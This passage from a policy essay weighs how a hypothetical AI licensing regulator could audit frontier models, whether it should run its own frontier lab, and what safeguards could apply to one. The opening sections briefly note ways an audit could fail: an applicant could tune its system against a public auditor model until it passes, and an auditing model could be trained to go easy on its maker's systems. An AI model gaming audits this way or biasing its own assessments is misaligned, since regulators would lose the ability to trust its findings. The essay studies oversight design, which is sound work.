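Auditors of AI increasingly need strong AI, as Anthropic did to search its transcripts. In this hypothetical case, the regulator would want a model to search the applicant's training records, attack its security and look for thoughts the decoder failed to translate. A regulator that was still a full frontier lab could use its own model, although that model would have no more experience of the new architecture than its makers. A regulator that builds no models could get one from three places.

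The regulator could use the other licensees' models, which would be the most capable. But a rival's model would then help judge the applicant, and the rival might record everything the regulator typed in. Abecassis and colleagues warn that providers of closed models can restrict, degrade or cut off service to foreign countries that rely on them, and a licensee in a dispute with its regulator could do the same. Licence terms could require each developer to install a copy of its model on the regulator's computers. The regulator would still not know whether a developer had trained its model to be lenient towards its own systems or hard on other developers', so it should give the same task to several models and investigate any differences.

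With an open-weight model, the regulator could keep the applicant's secrets in its own building, and nobody outside could switch the model off. But the model would be weaker. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. An audit is more like a private test, because the model would not have been trained on it.

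The weaker model may still be good enough for some of the work. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A model that can do this could find real weaknesses in an applicant's security. It is much less clear that it could catch a more capable model hiding something. The applicant could download the same auditor and practise against it until its own system passed. Abecassis and colleagues also expect governments to want to stop the release of the strongest open models for security reasons. If governments did, the regulator would be left with an old model.

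A model commissioned specially for auditing would be harder to practise against. If the regulator hired a licensee to build it from scratch, the same conflict of interest would return, and if the regulator hired its own team, it would be running a frontier lab again. The most practical choice is probably to train an open-weight model further, in secret, on past audits and planted faults. The regulator could use this model on confidential material and the licensees' stronger models on tasks that reveal no secrets, such as inventing new tests. A person should check any finding that decides an application, whichever model produced it.

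### The lab as a hazard

If frontier models are dangerous enough to need a licence, a full frontier lab would add to the danger as well as teach the regulator, even if a treaty body ran it. Thieves could steal its weights, its staff could lose control of a model, and its progress could push licensees to go faster. Its safety research could be dangerous too. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that MAGIC might make systems easier to control by finding ways to get the same ability from a smaller black-box model. If the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful.

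The usual reply is that a public lab could go slower. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC stop building whenever it could not prove a system safe, and wait for new evidence. A company under competitive pressure finds this difficult. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves AI. A lab that did not depend on sales could pause in situations where Anthropic apparently thinks it cannot.

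This reply was stronger while the consortium had its monopoly. After conversion, the reason for keeping a frontier lab is to understand what licensees are building, and a lab that paused for six months would have a model no better than those anyone can download for free. The lab could go slowly and still keep up only if the regulator slowed the licensees too. That might be right on safety grounds, but the regulator would then be setting a limit that also kept its own lab in the lead.

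Even without customers, the lab would face pressure from its member states. Having paid $11 billion a year, they would want results, and some would want the models for their armed forces. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a hurry even though it sold no reactors. A safety research lab would pose some of these dangers on a smaller scale, mainly if its methods leaked or it failed to protect licensees' weights.

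### Counting the errors

This rough calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the regulator would have to learn from building to make up for these drawbacks. Suppose the regulator receives 100 applications for unfamiliar architectures, of which 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe.

With a full frontier lab, the regulator approves 20 per cent of the dangerous designs and refuses 30 per cent of the safe ones, because of attachment and competition. The corresponding figures are 25 and 15 per cent with a safety research lab, and 40 and 10 per cent after divestment. The table also includes a full-lab case in which applicants hold back so much that the regulator approves 30 per cent of the dangerous designs. The last column counts each unsafe approval as 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

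| | Unsafe approvals | Wrongful refusals | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frontier lab, open applicants | 4 | 24 | 104 |
| Full frontier lab, guarded applicants | 6 | 24 | 144 |
| Safety research lab | 5 | 12 | 112 |
| Divestment | 8 | 8 | 168 |

The full frontier lab ranks first if applicants are open with it, and below the safety research lab if they are not. Their order reverses when the full lab's rate of unsafe approvals passes 22 per cent. To keep its lead, the full lab therefore has to learn enough by building to outweigh, by a small margin, what licensees hide from it because it builds. Even if applicants were open, it would lose its lead if it trained one unsafe model of its own during the 100 applications, because its total would rise from 104 to 124.

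The result also depends on the weight given to unsafe approvals. If an unsafe approval were less than 12 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the safety research lab would beat the full lab even with open applicants. Many people would put the figure for frontier AI far above 20. Wrongful refusals would then hardly affect the comparison, and the better lab would be the one that misses fewer dangerous designs.

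The result for divestment assumes a trusting regulator. A regulator that distrusted everything it did not understand might approve only 20 per cent of the dangerous designs but refuse half of the safe ones. Its total would be 120, close to the safety research lab's, so a regulator's temperament could matter as much as its laboratory. However, few developers would propose anything new to such a regulator.

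Nobody knows the real rates, and accidents would be a terrible way to learn them. An outside body could give reviewers a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, then compare how many mistakes were made by reviewers who had recently trained frontier models and by those who had not. That would test whether building models improves judgement, but not how much applicants would hide, so the full lab might look better in the trial than it would be in practice.

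### Conditions for keeping a lab

If members kept a frontier lab, they could give licensing decisions to a panel of outsiders instead, appointed for one application and with no recent ties to any developer. The panel would hear the lab's evidence and the applicant's response, and decide which experiments to repeat. In the decoder case, the panel could name in advance the result that would satisfy it, so that reviewers couldn't keep asking for experiments indefinitely. The panel would still depend on the lab for much of its information, so it would need money to commission tests elsewhere.

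Members could also forbid the lab to sell anything. This would remove its commercial reason to delay the applicant and some of the applicant's reason to keep secrets, but governments would have to cover all the lab's costs. The ban would have to include free use by member governments, because that would take customers from licensees just as sales do. It would not change the scientists' attachment to their own designs.

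Members could reduce the danger directly by forbidding the regulator to train anything more capable than the best open-weight model. A thief would then gain little from stealing its weights, and licensees would have less to fear from it as a competitor. The regulator would have to use its licensees' models to study dangers that appear only at the frontier, under powers written into their licences. If developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models, the limit on capability could instead match the best licensed model from, say, six months earlier. The lab could still learn applicants' methods from their applications, so those methods would need protection. A lab that kept to this limit and sold nothing would in effect be a safety research lab.

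Finally, members could have the lab close after three years unless they voted to renew it. To win the vote, the lab would have to list the licensing decisions that changed because of something its staff learned by building models. An outside reviewer would check whether ordinary testing, or a recent recruit from a developer, could have found the same thing. Staff would start looking for other jobs well before the deadline, so members should vote at least a year ahead of it.
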